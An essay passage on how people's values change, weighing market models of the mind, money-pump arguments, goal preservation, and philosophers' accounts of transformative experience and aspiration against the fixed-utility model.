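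Van de Cruys and colleagues have a more interesting reply, because they deny that people like what they can already predict. They cite a large meta-analysis of studies on repeated exposure, most of which found that liking rose and then fell. As noted earlier, students liked some paintings less the more they saw them, so repetition can't be all that matters. In a 1970 experiment, people preferred moderately blurred photographs, which also prompted the most guesses about what they showed. People therefore seem to have been drawn to the most uncertain pictures, not to moderately clear ones.

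On their account, people enjoy *progress* in making sense of something. Neither an easy picture nor a hopeless one offers progress, which would explain why people so often choose something in between. It would also explain why uncertainty is sometimes delightful and sometimes frightening. They discuss the psychologist Paul Silvia's theory of curiosity, in which people are drawn to something new only if they also expect to be able to understand it.

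Learning progress explains the gruel well, because the prisoner learned everything there was to learn about it in the first week. But it saves the theory by giving up the simple rule, since counts record what a person has already met, while progress depends on what she has yet to master. Like Dayan and Brielmann's formula for beauty, it also explains why people tire of things better than why they stay attached to them. Daniel, for example, has known his hill for years. He may keep finding something new there, or his attachment may now depend on something closer to a count of past experiences.

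People also expect many things they don't want. Daniel expects his knees to ache on the way down, and would be surprised if they didn't. Active inference can allow for this only by using two separate sets of probabilities, one for what he predicts will happen if he follows a given plan and another for what he prefers. This brings back the division between beliefs and values, in something like the form Nesov described, with two probability functions. The wants have the same form as beliefs, as the reply to the Go comment claimed, but they are still not beliefs about what will happen.

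We must also decide which experiences should count. Suppose Mina watches ten games, eight with the early corner invasion and two with an older opening. If she counts how often she sees each opening, her preference for the invasion rises to 0.75, but she has learned only what is fashionable. She could instead keep a separate count of wins and losses for each opening. If the invasion won three times and lost five, its counts go from (1, 1) to (4, 6), for a score of 0.4. If the older opening won both its games, its counts go to (3, 1), for a score of 0.75. Her taste then responds to something that matters, but the scores are estimates of how often each opening wins, which a defender of the fixed-utility model would readily call beliefs.

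## Could wants compete like firms in an economy?

If Mina counts her wins with each opening, she has a record of how well each of her tastes has served her, but the record doesn't decide which taste she acts on. Comparing wants to pie-makers suggests how it could. A firm whose pies sell has more money to spend next year, so its good record gives it more influence without anyone having to review it.

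In a market model of the mind, each want holds some capital. When the person decides what to do, every want makes a bid, which is normally the reward it promises if she acts on it. A want can't bid more than it has. The person acts on the want with the highest bid. That want pays its bid and receives whatever reward follows, so its profit is the reward minus the bid.

### Three Saturdays

Suppose Daniel spent his Saturdays playing golf before he came to love the hill. His want for golf has 15 units of capital and promises a reward of 9. His new want for the hill has 6 units and promises 6. But he has tired of golf, which now yields only 1, while a morning on the hill would yield 7.

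| Saturday | Golf: capital | Golf: bid | Hill: capital | Hill: bid | Daniel's choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 9 | 6 | 6 | Golf | 1 |
| Second | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | Golf | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | Hill | 7 |

After the first Saturday, golf has 15 − 9 + 1 = 7 units left. It still promises 9 but can bid only 7. That is just enough to win again, and it leaves golf with 7 − 7 + 1 = 1. On the third Saturday the hill wins, and its capital rises to 6 − 6 + 7 = 7.

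Daniel never had to conclude that he no longer liked golf. His want for golf still promised 9, but it no longer had the capital to back that promise. Nothing in him protected that want, and it didn't need protection because another want was ready to take over. His want for the hill could simply pull him towards the hill, without any thought of reward, and still depend on reward for its capital.

### Baum's Hayek machine

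Many activities bring a reward only after a long series of steps. Eric Baum, a researcher at the NEC Research Institute, designed a market for such cases in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). He named it Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. The "idiots" in the title are small computer programs, none of which has a model of the whole task.

In Baum's market, the winner of each auction pays its bid to the winner of the previous one. It then acts, collects any reward, and receives the next winner's bid. In effect, it buys control of the world, changes something, and sells control on. Here is how that might work for one of Daniel's mornings:

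| What Daniel does | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets his boots out | 2 | 5 from the next winner | 3 |
| Drives to the hill | 5 | 7 from the next winner | 2 |
| Climbs it | 7 | 8 in reward | 1 |

The want to get the boots out earns no reward directly, but it makes a profit because the next want will pay for a situation in which the boots are ready. If the reward for the climb fell to 4, the want to climb would lose 3 each time until it bid less or ran out of capital. The want to drive would then receive less, and so on back to the boots. The drop in value would spread backwards one step at a time, as it does when a reinforcement learner updates its value estimates.

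*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version that begins with random computer code. Each program estimates the value of the situation its actions would lead to, and bids that amount or its entire wealth, whichever is less. A program with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy some capital, and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. Programs pay a small tax on the computing they do, and the system deletes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

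Their main test was a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The system had to copy the first stack onto the second by moving one block at a time among the other three. It got a reward only if it completed the copy and then signalled that it had finished. The best run solved almost 90% of the puzzles with 200 blocks to copy, while competing methods failed above eight. That system used a built-in function that counted how many blocks were correct. Without it, the programs managed stacks of about 50.

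The programs divided up the work without being told to. A few cleared wrong blocks off the second stack, about a thousand specialised in adding blocks, and others declared the job finished. Hundreds of programs might act in turn on a single puzzle. The system also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube, but then stopped improving.

The market's rules mattered a great deal. In one variation, Baum and Durdanovic chose the winner by lottery, with higher bids getting better odds, and the system never solved a puzzle with more than six blocks.

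A recent project, *Economy of Minds*, replaces Baum's programs with agents that all run on one language model and differ in their instructions, bids and wealth. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, these agents have coordinated on tasks in mathematics, finance and computer hardware design.

These systems show that programs with narrow aims can complete long projects with nothing in overall charge, though they aren't evidence that brains hold auctions. Anna Salamon made the original comparison with pie-makers, and the discussion of her post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* includes a practical reason why a mind might work in a similar way. A mind whose only goal is to explore one branch of mathematics may need results from other branches, and checking that every helper is working towards that goal takes a lot of work. It might do better with helpers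 who love mathematics in general and need little supervision.

### What the later theory proves

The rules of Daniel's three Saturdays come, with one omission, from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), who wanted a standard of rationality for agents that can't work everything out. Suppose you can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of an extremely remote binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under standard theory, you should calculate the digit, which no computer could do in practice. The sensible course is to treat the digit like a coin toss, worth 0.5, and take the 0.6.

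Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. A rational agent must meet two conditions:

- No overestimation: in the long run, the rewards the agent predicts are no higher on average than those it gets.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent predicts, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent can go on rejecting it only if the total shortfall in those tests grows without limit.

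For each test, the shortfall is the promise minus the reward. Golf had a promise of 9 and a reward of 1 on each of two Saturdays, so its total shortfall is 8 + 8 = 16.

These conditions give the sensible answer about pi. The hypothesis "take the certain 0.6, and you will get 0.6" is always correct, so its shortfall is always zero and the agent can't keep predicting less than 0.6. Since the agent also mustn't overestimate, it has to earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do that only by taking the certain payment nearly every time.

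Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an auction like Daniel's produces an agent that meets both conditions, provided each hypothesis also receives a small allowance. Without one, golf could never win again, even if Daniel would now enjoy it. In one of their suggested schemes, the first hypothesis on the list receives an allowance proportional to 1/*n* in round *n*, or 10/*n* units on Daniel's scale. Daniel would therefore keep returning to golf, but less and less often. If golf started to receive this allowance on the fourth Saturday, it would gain 2.5 + 2 + 1.7 = 6.2 units in three weeks and could outbid the hill on the seventh. If it ran out of capital on the thousandth Saturday, it would take about 650 weeks to save the 5 units it needs to catch up.

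They also prove that if one option always guarantees a certain reward, and the agent can readily identify that option, the agent's average reward will in the long run be at least that high. If the option is instead a gamble whose results the agent can't predict, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least the gamble's average payoff. But the agent has to do more computing than the hypotheses it tests.

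These results describe what happens in the limit, not after any particular number of Saturdays. The agent also judges each decision by its immediate reward, so it would have no reason to get the boots out. Oesterheld and colleagues say that none of the theories they discuss applies directly to humans. Their hypotheses are also more like tips than wants, because each one includes a claim about reward that can turn out to be false.

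### Why a group of wants may break the independence axiom

Under the independence axiom, adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options shouldn't change which one Joan prefers. But Salamon points out that an economy can violate the axiom, because its members spend money to prepare for events that may not happen.

Suppose Joan's want for music has 12 units of capital, her want for the hills has 10, and each bids all it has. On an ordinary Saturday, she stays in and plays records. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a friend will offer her a concert ticket. Her want for music spends 5 units on preparation, and Joan studies the score all week. If no ticket comes, music has only 7 units left and she goes to the hills. The chance of a concert has reversed her choice between records and the hills.

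Salamon credits the idea to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the independence axiom for groups that want to be fair to their members. In his main example, a married couple are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered a job in California. He would like that best of all, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the plan already gives Bob a high chance of his first choice.

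Garrabrant proposes that such a group should work out each member's expected utility and rank plans by the geometric average. For two members with equal weight, this means multiplying the two numbers. We can give Alice utilities of 6 for Atlanta and 2 for Boston or California, and Bob 2 for Atlanta, 7 for Boston and 10 for California:

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
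| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Boston | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| A fair coin toss between them | 4 | 4.5 | 18 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 9.4 | 18.8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.8 | 8.4 | 23.5 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but Atlanta becomes the better fallback once California is likely. They also prefer a coin toss between the two cities to either city for certain. This violates the independence axiom, under which the expected utility of the toss would lie between those of the two cities.

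One reply is that the couple value fairness as part of the outcome. Moving to Atlanta after a fair toss is a different outcome from moving there because Alice got her way, and if we describe the two separately, the couple no longer violate the axiom. Salamon accepts that one could describe the couple this way, but finds it more natural to say that they violate the axiom. Another reply is that Bob could get his way and compensate Alice. Garrabrant deliberately chose a decision too big for compensation to be easy.

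The first reply is convincing for Alice and Bob, since people care how others reach decisions that affect them, but less so for wants within one person. Joan's love of music doesn't resent losing to the hills, so no want in the group need value fairness. Salamon suggests that a mind made of many small parts may hold together only if it treats them fairly. Fairness would then be a rule that keeps the group going, not something Joan wants from her Saturdays. But nobody has shown that human wants need such a rule, and Baum's programs did well in a market that let the losers go broke.

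### Pledges instead of bids

Salamon's *Believing In* (2024) makes a looser comparison with markets. She once asked volunteers at a rationality workshop to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". She later decided they weren't confused. On her account, believing *in* something means thinking it will be worth the effort people put into it, or putting in some of that effort oneself. She compares ordinary beliefs to bets and "believing in" to backing a project on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards things that don't exist yet.

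A pledge is different from a forecast. Bob may put years of work into a bakery and not be very surprised if it fails. Salamon might write a difficult email as though it will take three hours but predict that it will take longer, because the target helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence. But people revise both kinds of belief with experience. Salamon's example is people who believed in Marxism until they learned about Stalin.

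In a footnote, she sketches a toy model in which the currency is reputation. People, or parts of one person's mind, pledge support to projects, and a project goes ahead once it has enough. If others like the result, its backers gain reputation, and their next pledges count for more. Suppose it takes 10 units of support to turn a party into a dance. Fred's support counts for 5 because his last party went well, and two friends add 3 each, so the dancing starts. If his last party had flopped and his support counted for only 2, the total would be 8 and the dancing wouldn't start.

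Daniel's walks could get started this way too, with his love of birds, his liking for company and his worry about his heart all contributing. In Baum's auctions, by contrast, the highest bidder gets complete control. Salamon doesn't claim her model is literally true, and she gives no equations for it.

### What counts as profit?

All these markets need a currency, which gives a defender of the fixed-utility model her best objection. Baum's programs ultimately earned their money from one source, the reward for a finished stack. Baum observed that the prices in his market come to estimate future reward, which makes them a form of value estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise assume that rewards come from outside the agent. The defender can say that both systems have one fixed end, total reward, and that their "wants" are tools kept only while they are useful.

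She is right about these systems as wholes. But if the currency is reward in the brain, the model makes a doubtful prediction about people. The safe, free drug discussed earlier would give Daniel far more reward than the hill. A hypothesis that recommended the drug would promise more than he now expects, so under the coverage condition he would have to try it. The drug would deliver the promised reward, and he would have to keep taking it or find something equally rewarding. Either people who would refuse the drug fall short of this standard of rationality, or the profit that sustains their wants isn't reward in the brain.

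Suppose the wants themselves determined when capital was created. Daniel might have a want to collect stamps and a want to admire his collection, each of which creates a unit of capital for the other whenever he acts on it. Both wants would grow forever, whatever else happened to him. Baum and Durdanovic saw something like this when they relaxed their rule that whatever one program pays, another must receive. The programs exploited every way of creating money and did little to solve the puzzles.

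Besides conserving money, the economy needs income from outside. Without it, the same capital would just circulate among the wants, and any tax would gradually use it up. When Baum and Durdanovic let money drain away too fast, the system collapsed into programs that behaved almost at random.

So a market of wants needs income that the wants can't produce themselves, but it can come from several sources. Daniel's wants might earn something when he is warm and fed, when his friends are pleased to see him, and when he identifies a bird. His wants don't fully control any of these, which limits how far they can drift. They could drift a long way when the outside income is nearly the same whatever he chooses, as with two similar brands of coffee. This would fit the experiments in which people came to prefer a holiday they only thought they had chosen.

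With several sources of income, however, something has to determine how much each is worth. If an hour with friends always counts for as much as three new birds, the defender can add everything up and call the total a fixed utility function. If that rate can change, Daniel's wants can drift as it does. Salamon's currency has a similar weakness. One person can't award himself a reputation, but the people of a town can change their minds about what deserves one, and then everyone's projects will change together.

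### Who protects the market?

Daniel's want for golf didn't need a way to protect itself, but the auction did need rules that bidders couldn't cheat. In Baum's machine this was easy because the programs couldn't alter the rules or their own bank balances. A brain may be less secure. An addictive drug can act directly on the brain's reward system, much as a forger prints money instead of earning it. The want for the drug could then outbid every other want while making the person's life worse.

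Salamon acknowledges that she knows no mathematics for how an economy protects itself against invaders, thieves or people who would take over its central bank, so she offers economies only as a possible example of a stable kind of mind. She notes that some city-states did manage to protect themselves. She also knows no mathematics for how an agent with a fixed utility function would stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind, so she considers the two models even on this point.

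But the gap is a bigger problem for the market model, whose main appeal was that no want had to resist change. If the market itself needs protection, some part of the person has to protect it, and that part can't be as easy to replace as a taste for golf.

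## Does a person whose values change choose badly?

Competition among a person's wants, like a market, needs something stable to protect it. Many economists and philosophers think the wants themselves should also be stable, because a person whose wants change can repeatedly pay to undo her own choices.

Suppose Joan has a cinema ticket for Saturday. On Monday she would rather go on a guided walk, so she pays a friend 1 dollar to swap the ticket for a place on the walk. On Tuesday she would rather see the film, and pays 1 dollar to swap back. She now has the ticket she started with and 2 dollars less. She cared about money on both days, so on either day she should agree that making neither swap would have been better than making both.

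### Two ways to lose money

Joan's trades look like a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to a person but together are certain to leave her worse off. But a standard money pump exploits a cycle in what someone wants at a single time. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic who cares about both rank and salary. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in rank costs him only a little money. But he also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays much more.

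The academic starts with the full professorship. He pays the dean $20 to exchange it for the assistant professorship, another $20 to exchange that for the associate professorship, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. He now has the same job and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

The academic wants the same things throughout. Joan's preferences change between Monday and Tuesday, but on neither day do they form a cycle.

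As Gustafsson acknowledges, an academic who knew what the dean was planning could refuse one of the trades. A better version works even on someone who foresees every offer. The dean asks for $20 to leave the academic in peace with his full professorship. If he refuses, the dean will offer the associate professorship, and if he refuses that, the assistant professorship. Accepting any offer ends the bargaining.

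The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take the assistant professorship over the full one. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and he would take the associate one. So if he refuses to pay $20, he will end up as an associate professor. He would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so he pays to keep the job he already had.

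Foresight helps Joan more, at least in the original example. If she knows on Monday that she will swap back on Tuesday, she can see that she would end up with the same ticket and 2 dollars less, so she can refuse to trade. But suppose she starts with the place on the walk and knows that on Tuesday she will accept an offer to exchange it for the ticket. On Monday she still strongly prefers the walk, so she pays her friend 1 dollar not to make the offer. She could have kept her place for free by refusing the offer on Tuesday, but she knows she wouldn't.

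So a person whose values change can also end up paying for what she already has. That doesn't show she is irrational in the way the academic is. Gustafsson keeps preferences constant in all his examples because he wants to show that a particular set of preferences is at fault. Joan's Monday preferences cause her no trouble until her Tuesday preferences replace them. Two people, each with consistent preferences, can waste money in the same way, as when one turns up the heating and the other opens a window.

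How much a person loses also depends on how they change. If Daniel loses interest in golf, sells his clubs and buys walking boots, he pays once and has what he now wants. Even if he returned to golf ten years later, he would have had ten years' use of the boots. Joan loses because she reverses herself before she has benefited from the first trade.

Some apparent reversals aren't changes of value. Someone who likes to wear a coat in January and a shirt in July pays for both and gets what she wants. The discussion of the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* makes the more general point that a person who is content to keep repeating a cycle of choices may like that history of the world, and her preferences among whole histories needn't form a cycle. This defence doesn't fit Joan, who has no wish for a week of swapping tickets. It would also excuse any behaviour unless we limited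 which differences between histories can count. Gustafsson limits these differences by treating two outcomes as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other.

### Planning against one's later self

The economist Robert Strotz studied this kind of conflict in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). He asked whether someone who makes the best plan for her future will still think it best when the time comes. She may not, even if her likes and dislikes haven't changed.

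Suppose Mina plans on Thursday to spend Friday evening on tedious Go problems. The boredom will reduce her enjoyment of Friday by 6, and the practice will increase her enjoyment of Saturday's game by 10. If she always counts everything after the current day at half its value, the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on Thursday. On Friday the boredom counts in full, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, and she drops it.

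If she instead halved the value for *each* day of delay, the plan would be worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = −0.5 on Thursday and −1 on Friday, so she would never have made it. Strotz showed that, in general, people who discount the future according to how far off it is will keep to their plans only if they discount at a constant rate like this. So a person can work against her later self without any change in what she finds rewarding.

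Mina might never notice the pattern and keep making plans that she abandons. Strotz thought that if she does notice, she can bind herself in advance, perhaps by arranging to meet a teacher on Friday. Or she can choose the best plan that she will actually follow.

She could also resolve to stick to her plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* examines six versions of this idea and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. If Mina would rather skip the problems on Friday, and this preference takes account of everything she cares about, Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational for her to do them. Having made a plan does not by itself give her a reason to follow it.

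In one version, adopting a plan changes what a person prefers. The academic could stop the dean from exploiting him by deciding to keep his full professorship, because the decision would make him prefer it to every other contract. Gustafsson answers that if the academic has to change his preferences to avoid exploitation, the old ones were at fault. That seems right, but it means that changing what one wants can sometimes prevent exploitation instead of causing it.

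Gustafsson's principles also count less against Joan than they first appear to. He assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the outcomes the person can still reach. By Tuesday, Joan can't get back the dollar she spent on Monday, so if she now prefers the film by more than a dollar, she should pay to swap back.

### Should people protect their goals?

Joan could have avoided all this by keeping her Monday preferences until Saturday. A second argument for protecting a goal is that someone who wants a cathedral finished should refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to it.

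Nick Bostrom, who thinks this argument applies to nearly all capable agents, lists four exceptions in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of advanced AI. If others can tell what an agent really wants, it may gain by coming to want something else, as a merchant who came to value keeping promises for its own sake would find more trading partners. An agent may also have reason to change if others care directly about what it wants, as a husband may wish that his wife shared his faith. It may want to be moved by certain goals, such as compassion rather than comfort. And it may drop a goal that takes more memory or thought than it is worth.

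Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised these exceptions in the discussion of *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Anna Salamon's post about the forms a mind can take. He guessed that the last one matters more for humans than for powerful AI systems, which could alter themselves in ways that people can't. Salamon was less sure, because any intelligent mind keeps meeting things it didn't expect, and she doubted that it could foresee enough of them to keep its goals stable.

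The argument is also limited to wants that a person would like satisfied even if she no longer had them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then.

| | Worth to her now, if she will still want it | Worth to her now, if she will have stopped wanting it |
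|---|---|---|
| A finished cathedral | 100 | 100 |
| A walk on Saturday | 10 | 0 |

If the pill would lower the chance of a finished cathedral from 60% to 50%, the builder would lose 10 in expected value. Suppose a different pill would replace Joan's love of walking with an equally strong love of films. She would lose a walk worth 10 and gain a film worth 10, so she has no reason to refuse. This would explain why the commenter who wanted to get outdoors each day for its own sake felt no urge to protect that want, since being outdoors would stop mattering to her if she stopped wanting it.

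People want to keep some of their wants and are open to replacing others. Someone may intend always to be honest with everyone, and to care about her child whatever happens. If she noticed that her new job was making her careless about the truth, she would try to resist the change. The same person may just be trying out pottery, and be glad if a friend talked her into something better. The cathedral argument gives her a reason to protect the first kind of want and almost none to protect the second.

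It also applies most directly to changes a person decides to make. As Byrnes observed, an intelligent agent will mostly change itself on purpose, and a plan to stop caring about something will look bad to an agent that still cares about it. But Daniel never planned to love the hill. To be sure of keeping his old values, he would have had to avoid any experience that might change them, and he couldn't have known which experiences those were.

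### What does avoiding exploitation require?

Salamon asked in a post whether every sufficiently intelligent mind will end up pursuing a fixed utility function, or whether that is one of several stable forms a mind can take. Some theorems suggest that every such mind will. She compared them to physics problems about a frictionless plane, because they are correct but leave out things that matter in the real world.

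Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought people were reading too much into the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. He thought the test that matters is roughly whether someone could sell you a set of trades or bets that is certain to lose. He said he doesn't know what he ultimately cares about, but he wouldn't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another straight back unless he really enjoyed taxi rides. Some utility function would describe a person who passes this test, but she doesn't need to know it or use it to make decisions.

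Byrnes replied that the argument is circular. If someone cares only about how the world will be in the distant future, trades that are certain to make that future worse give her a reason to change. But if she also cares about other things, such as how she behaves along the way, she can agree that her trades lose money and still want to make them. Another participant added that we could count her behaviour as part of the outcome, but then any behaviour would fit some utility function.

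Salamon objected that the theorem, as people apply it to real minds, assumes that keeping a mind in order takes no effort. A ruler who chooses unpopular policies may lose power, and someone who diets too strictly may lose control of himself. A company that hires brilliant young scientists has to spend a lot more to be sure they never disrupt its aims. People can also make friends by adopting those friends' values. She listed the independence axiom among the doubtful assumptions, for reasons like those in Garrabrant's example of the couple.

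Habryka agreed that independence was really in dispute but thought the rest of her list was compatible with the theorem, since a person can take account of upkeep and friendship without being exploitable. Salamon answered that the axioms describe an agent with preferences, and that they are hard to apply to the world without assuming a lasting mind that has those preferences.

Habryka is right about what the axioms say. But his test doesn't require values to stay the same for years, so the drawbacks Salamon describes matter here. Suppose Joan reverses herself once a month and loses $2 each time, or $24 a year. If she could prevent this only by giving up new friends and new places, she would be better off losing the money. A third participant suggested that avoiding exploitation is one of several pressures on a mind, and that we get an agent with a fixed utility function only by ignoring the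 others.

One of Habryka's critics also denied that exploitation arguments support all four axioms. Gustafsson thinks they support completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity. Suppose a person prefers two candy bars to one, but wouldn't accept even the tiniest chance of sudden death to get the second. No one can make her pay for something she could have kept for free. At worst, someone could charge her a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however small the risk.

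### Choices that change the chooser

People sometimes make choices that they expect to change their values, such as having children. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that they can't make these choices in the way decision theory recommends.

Paul's examples include emigrating, fighting in a war, finding a new faith and, more fancifully, becoming a vampire. Such an experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and changes some of her deepest preferences. To calculate an expected utility, she needs to know how good each outcome would be for her. But she can't know what it is like to be a parent until she is one, and by then she will be judging by different preferences. Paul suggests that she could instead decide by asking whether she wants to discover what that life would be like and who she would become.

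The main objection is that we can estimate the value of an experience without being able to imagine it. Kate, the teenager choosing a career in Schmidtz's example, has never operated on anyone. But she can ask surgeons how they feel about their work and find out how many quit. If she concludes that she has a 75% chance of rating life as a surgeon at 9 and a 25% chance of rating it at 1, its expected value is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew made this objection in 2015, treating a person's future utilities as one more thing she is uncertain about.

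Paul thinks that someone who chose this way would be replacing her own view of her life with statistics about strangers. That may be uncomfortable, but people rely on strangers' experience for other serious decisions, such as whether to have an operation. The harder part of Paul's problem is that the 7 is the rating a future Kate would give. The present Kate might rate the same life at 5, and she has to decide which rating to use.

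In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that she use both, along with the values she had in the past. She gives each of her selves a weight and averages their utilities, using her present beliefs for the probabilities. The future self who judges a career is the one that career would produce. Suppose Kate is choosing between surgery and music:

| | Past Kate (weight 0.1) | Present Kate (weight 0.3) | Future Kate (weight 0.6) | Weighted average |
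|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0.2 + 1.5 + 4.2 = 5.9 |
| Music | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0.6 + 2.1 + 3.0 = 5.7 |

Kate should choose surgery, though both her past and present selves prefer music. Her past self's preference has some weight because she may owe something to the girl who gave up her weekends to practise the violin. But if she gave her present self a weight of 0.6 and her future self only 0.3, surgery would score 5.3 and music 6.3, so she should choose music instead.

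The averages make sense only if all the Kates use the same scale, and we can't work out a common scale from choices alone. If the surgeon's units were half the size of the others', her 7 would count as 3.5, and the average for surgery would fall to 3.8. Pettigrew thinks people can compare the utilities of their different selves, and they do seem to make rough comparisons, as when someone says she enjoys her work more than she used to.

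The most serious objection is that the rule counts a future self's values no matter how she acquired them. Suppose a pill would make Kate love slot machines so much that she would rate a life spent playing them at 10, while her past and present selves rate it at 0. That life scores 0.6 × 10 = 6.0, which is higher than both surgery and music. Kate could avoid this result by giving less weight to selves who share few of her present values, but that would also count against becoming a parent or learning to love an unfamiliar kind of music. She can't set the weights sensibly without already knowing which changes would be good.

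### Futures that nobody has listed

To use Pettigrew's rule, Kate must also be able to describe her possible futures well enough to give them numbers. The economist Peter Hammond drops this requirement in *Bayesian Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened Decision Trees* (2024). He starts from the decision tree, a diagram whose branches are the choices a person may face and the events that may follow. He calls a tree "enlivened" when it gains branches that the person couldn't have included at the start. Kreps's diner, by contrast, acts as if she had a complete list of her possible tastes.

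Hammond's first example is the story of Odysseus and the Sirens. Ordinary sailors thought they were choosing between a short route past the Sirens' island and a long way round. Those who came near enough to hear the singing stayed on the island and died, an outcome they had not considered. Circe warned Odysseus about this outcome and told him of other options. His crew could block their ears with wax, and he could listen safely if they tied him to the mast. Economists usually read the story as being about changing tastes and the value of binding oneself. Hammond uses it to show how the set of possibilities itself can grow, which is different from learning which item on a fixed list is true.

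He suggests that people attach a single estimate to whatever they can't foresee. If *h* is the probability that something outside the tree happens, then:

value = (1 − h) × value of the future as foreseen + h × estimated value of the unforeseen future

Suppose Kate values a surgical career at 6 as she now pictures it. She thinks there is a 30% chance it will lead to something she can't yet describe, and she guesses this would be worth 9. The career is then worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9. If she had considered only what she could foresee, she would have preferred an office job with no surprises, worth 6.5.

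Hammond shows that a person can use such estimates and still meet the usual requirements of expected utility. She also needn't change her other beliefs to allow for a surprise. If Kate thought she was three times as likely to pass her exams as to fail them, she can keep those odds for the case where nothing unforeseen happens. Hammond also claims that any decision about whether to have a transformative experience involves a tree of this kind.

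The obvious difficulty is justifying the 9. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2025), a revised version of the paper, Hammond accepts that a fully rational person would need to justify her estimates, and that consistency doesn't justify them. He points out that some chess programs evaluate a position by playing many partly random games from it and averaging the results. But Kate can't try out a thousand careers, and careers have no agreed score as chess games do. Even experts leave out obvious branches. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, overlooked that the program Deep Fritz could checkmate him on the next move.

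The formula also doesn't determine whose values Kate should use for her estimate. A life she can't yet describe might be worth 9 to the person living it and 2 to Kate as she is now. Once she has settled that question, she can use Hammond's method to include the number in a decision.

### Working towards a value

Paul, Pettigrew and Hammond consider a person who makes a decision and is changed by the result. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often acquire values more gradually, by working at it. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, which currently puts her to sleep. She may promise herself chocolate for staying awake, but she isn't listening for the chocolate, and a good grade wouldn't satisfy her if she still didn't love the music.

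The student can't fully explain what is good about the music, because that is what she is trying to learn. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she has only begun to grasp. Schmidtz's broccoli eater also sets out to acquire a taste, but he does it for his health, which he already understands and values.

Callard's account makes Paul's problem look less severe. Each concert gives the student a slightly better idea of what she is after, and she can stop, so she doesn't have to judge a life of loving music before experiencing any of it and then commit to it all at once. A participant in the debate on Salamon's post described a similar process in design. A good vase should be strong, light, cheap and beautiful, but a designer can't say how much strength she would give up for beauty until she has held several vases that balance the two differently,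 so she finds out what she wants partly by making them.

The student wants to hear what is really in the music, and a desire to appreciate music gives her little guidance in doing that. If this desire were all she had, any state that felt like appreciation would satisfy it, including one produced by a drug. This is a problem for a defender of the fixed-utility model, who might reply that the desire is the value she needs and that she already has it.

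Callard holds that the values a person is working towards can justify the steps she takes to reach them, even before she fully has them. The main objection is that a recruit to a cult could say the same. He too begins with a vague sense that the members have found something, does exercises whose point he can't see, and ends up convinced that they were worthwhile. Callard's defender can reply that the recruit is deceived, whereas a music student learns to love something worth loving. That is probably true, but it relies on a separate judgement about the worth of music and the cult's teachings, since the two experiences feel much the same to the people having them.

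### Growth or corruption?

We side with the sailor before he hears the Sirens' song, when he still wants to get home, but with the music student after the class. So we can't tell growth from corruption by always trusting the earlier self or always trusting the later one.

Under the fixed-utility model, better information improves a person's choices, while any change to her utility function is damage by her current standards. But then the student's coming to love music counts as damage, just like the change in Kate after the slot-machine pill. A defender can describe the student's change as learning instead, but he could also say that Kate learned how enjoyable slot machines are. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. It can distinguish accurate estimates of reward from inaccurate ones, but a drug user may accurately estimate the reward from his next dose, so accuracy can't show that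 he is choosing badly.

As with the paintings and the holidays, we can ask whether the new love depends on what its object is like. By this test, Daniel's change looks like growth, because his love of the hill would probably not have grown if the hill had been dull and the company bad. Kate's doesn't, because the pill would have worked just as well if it had made her love watching paint dry.

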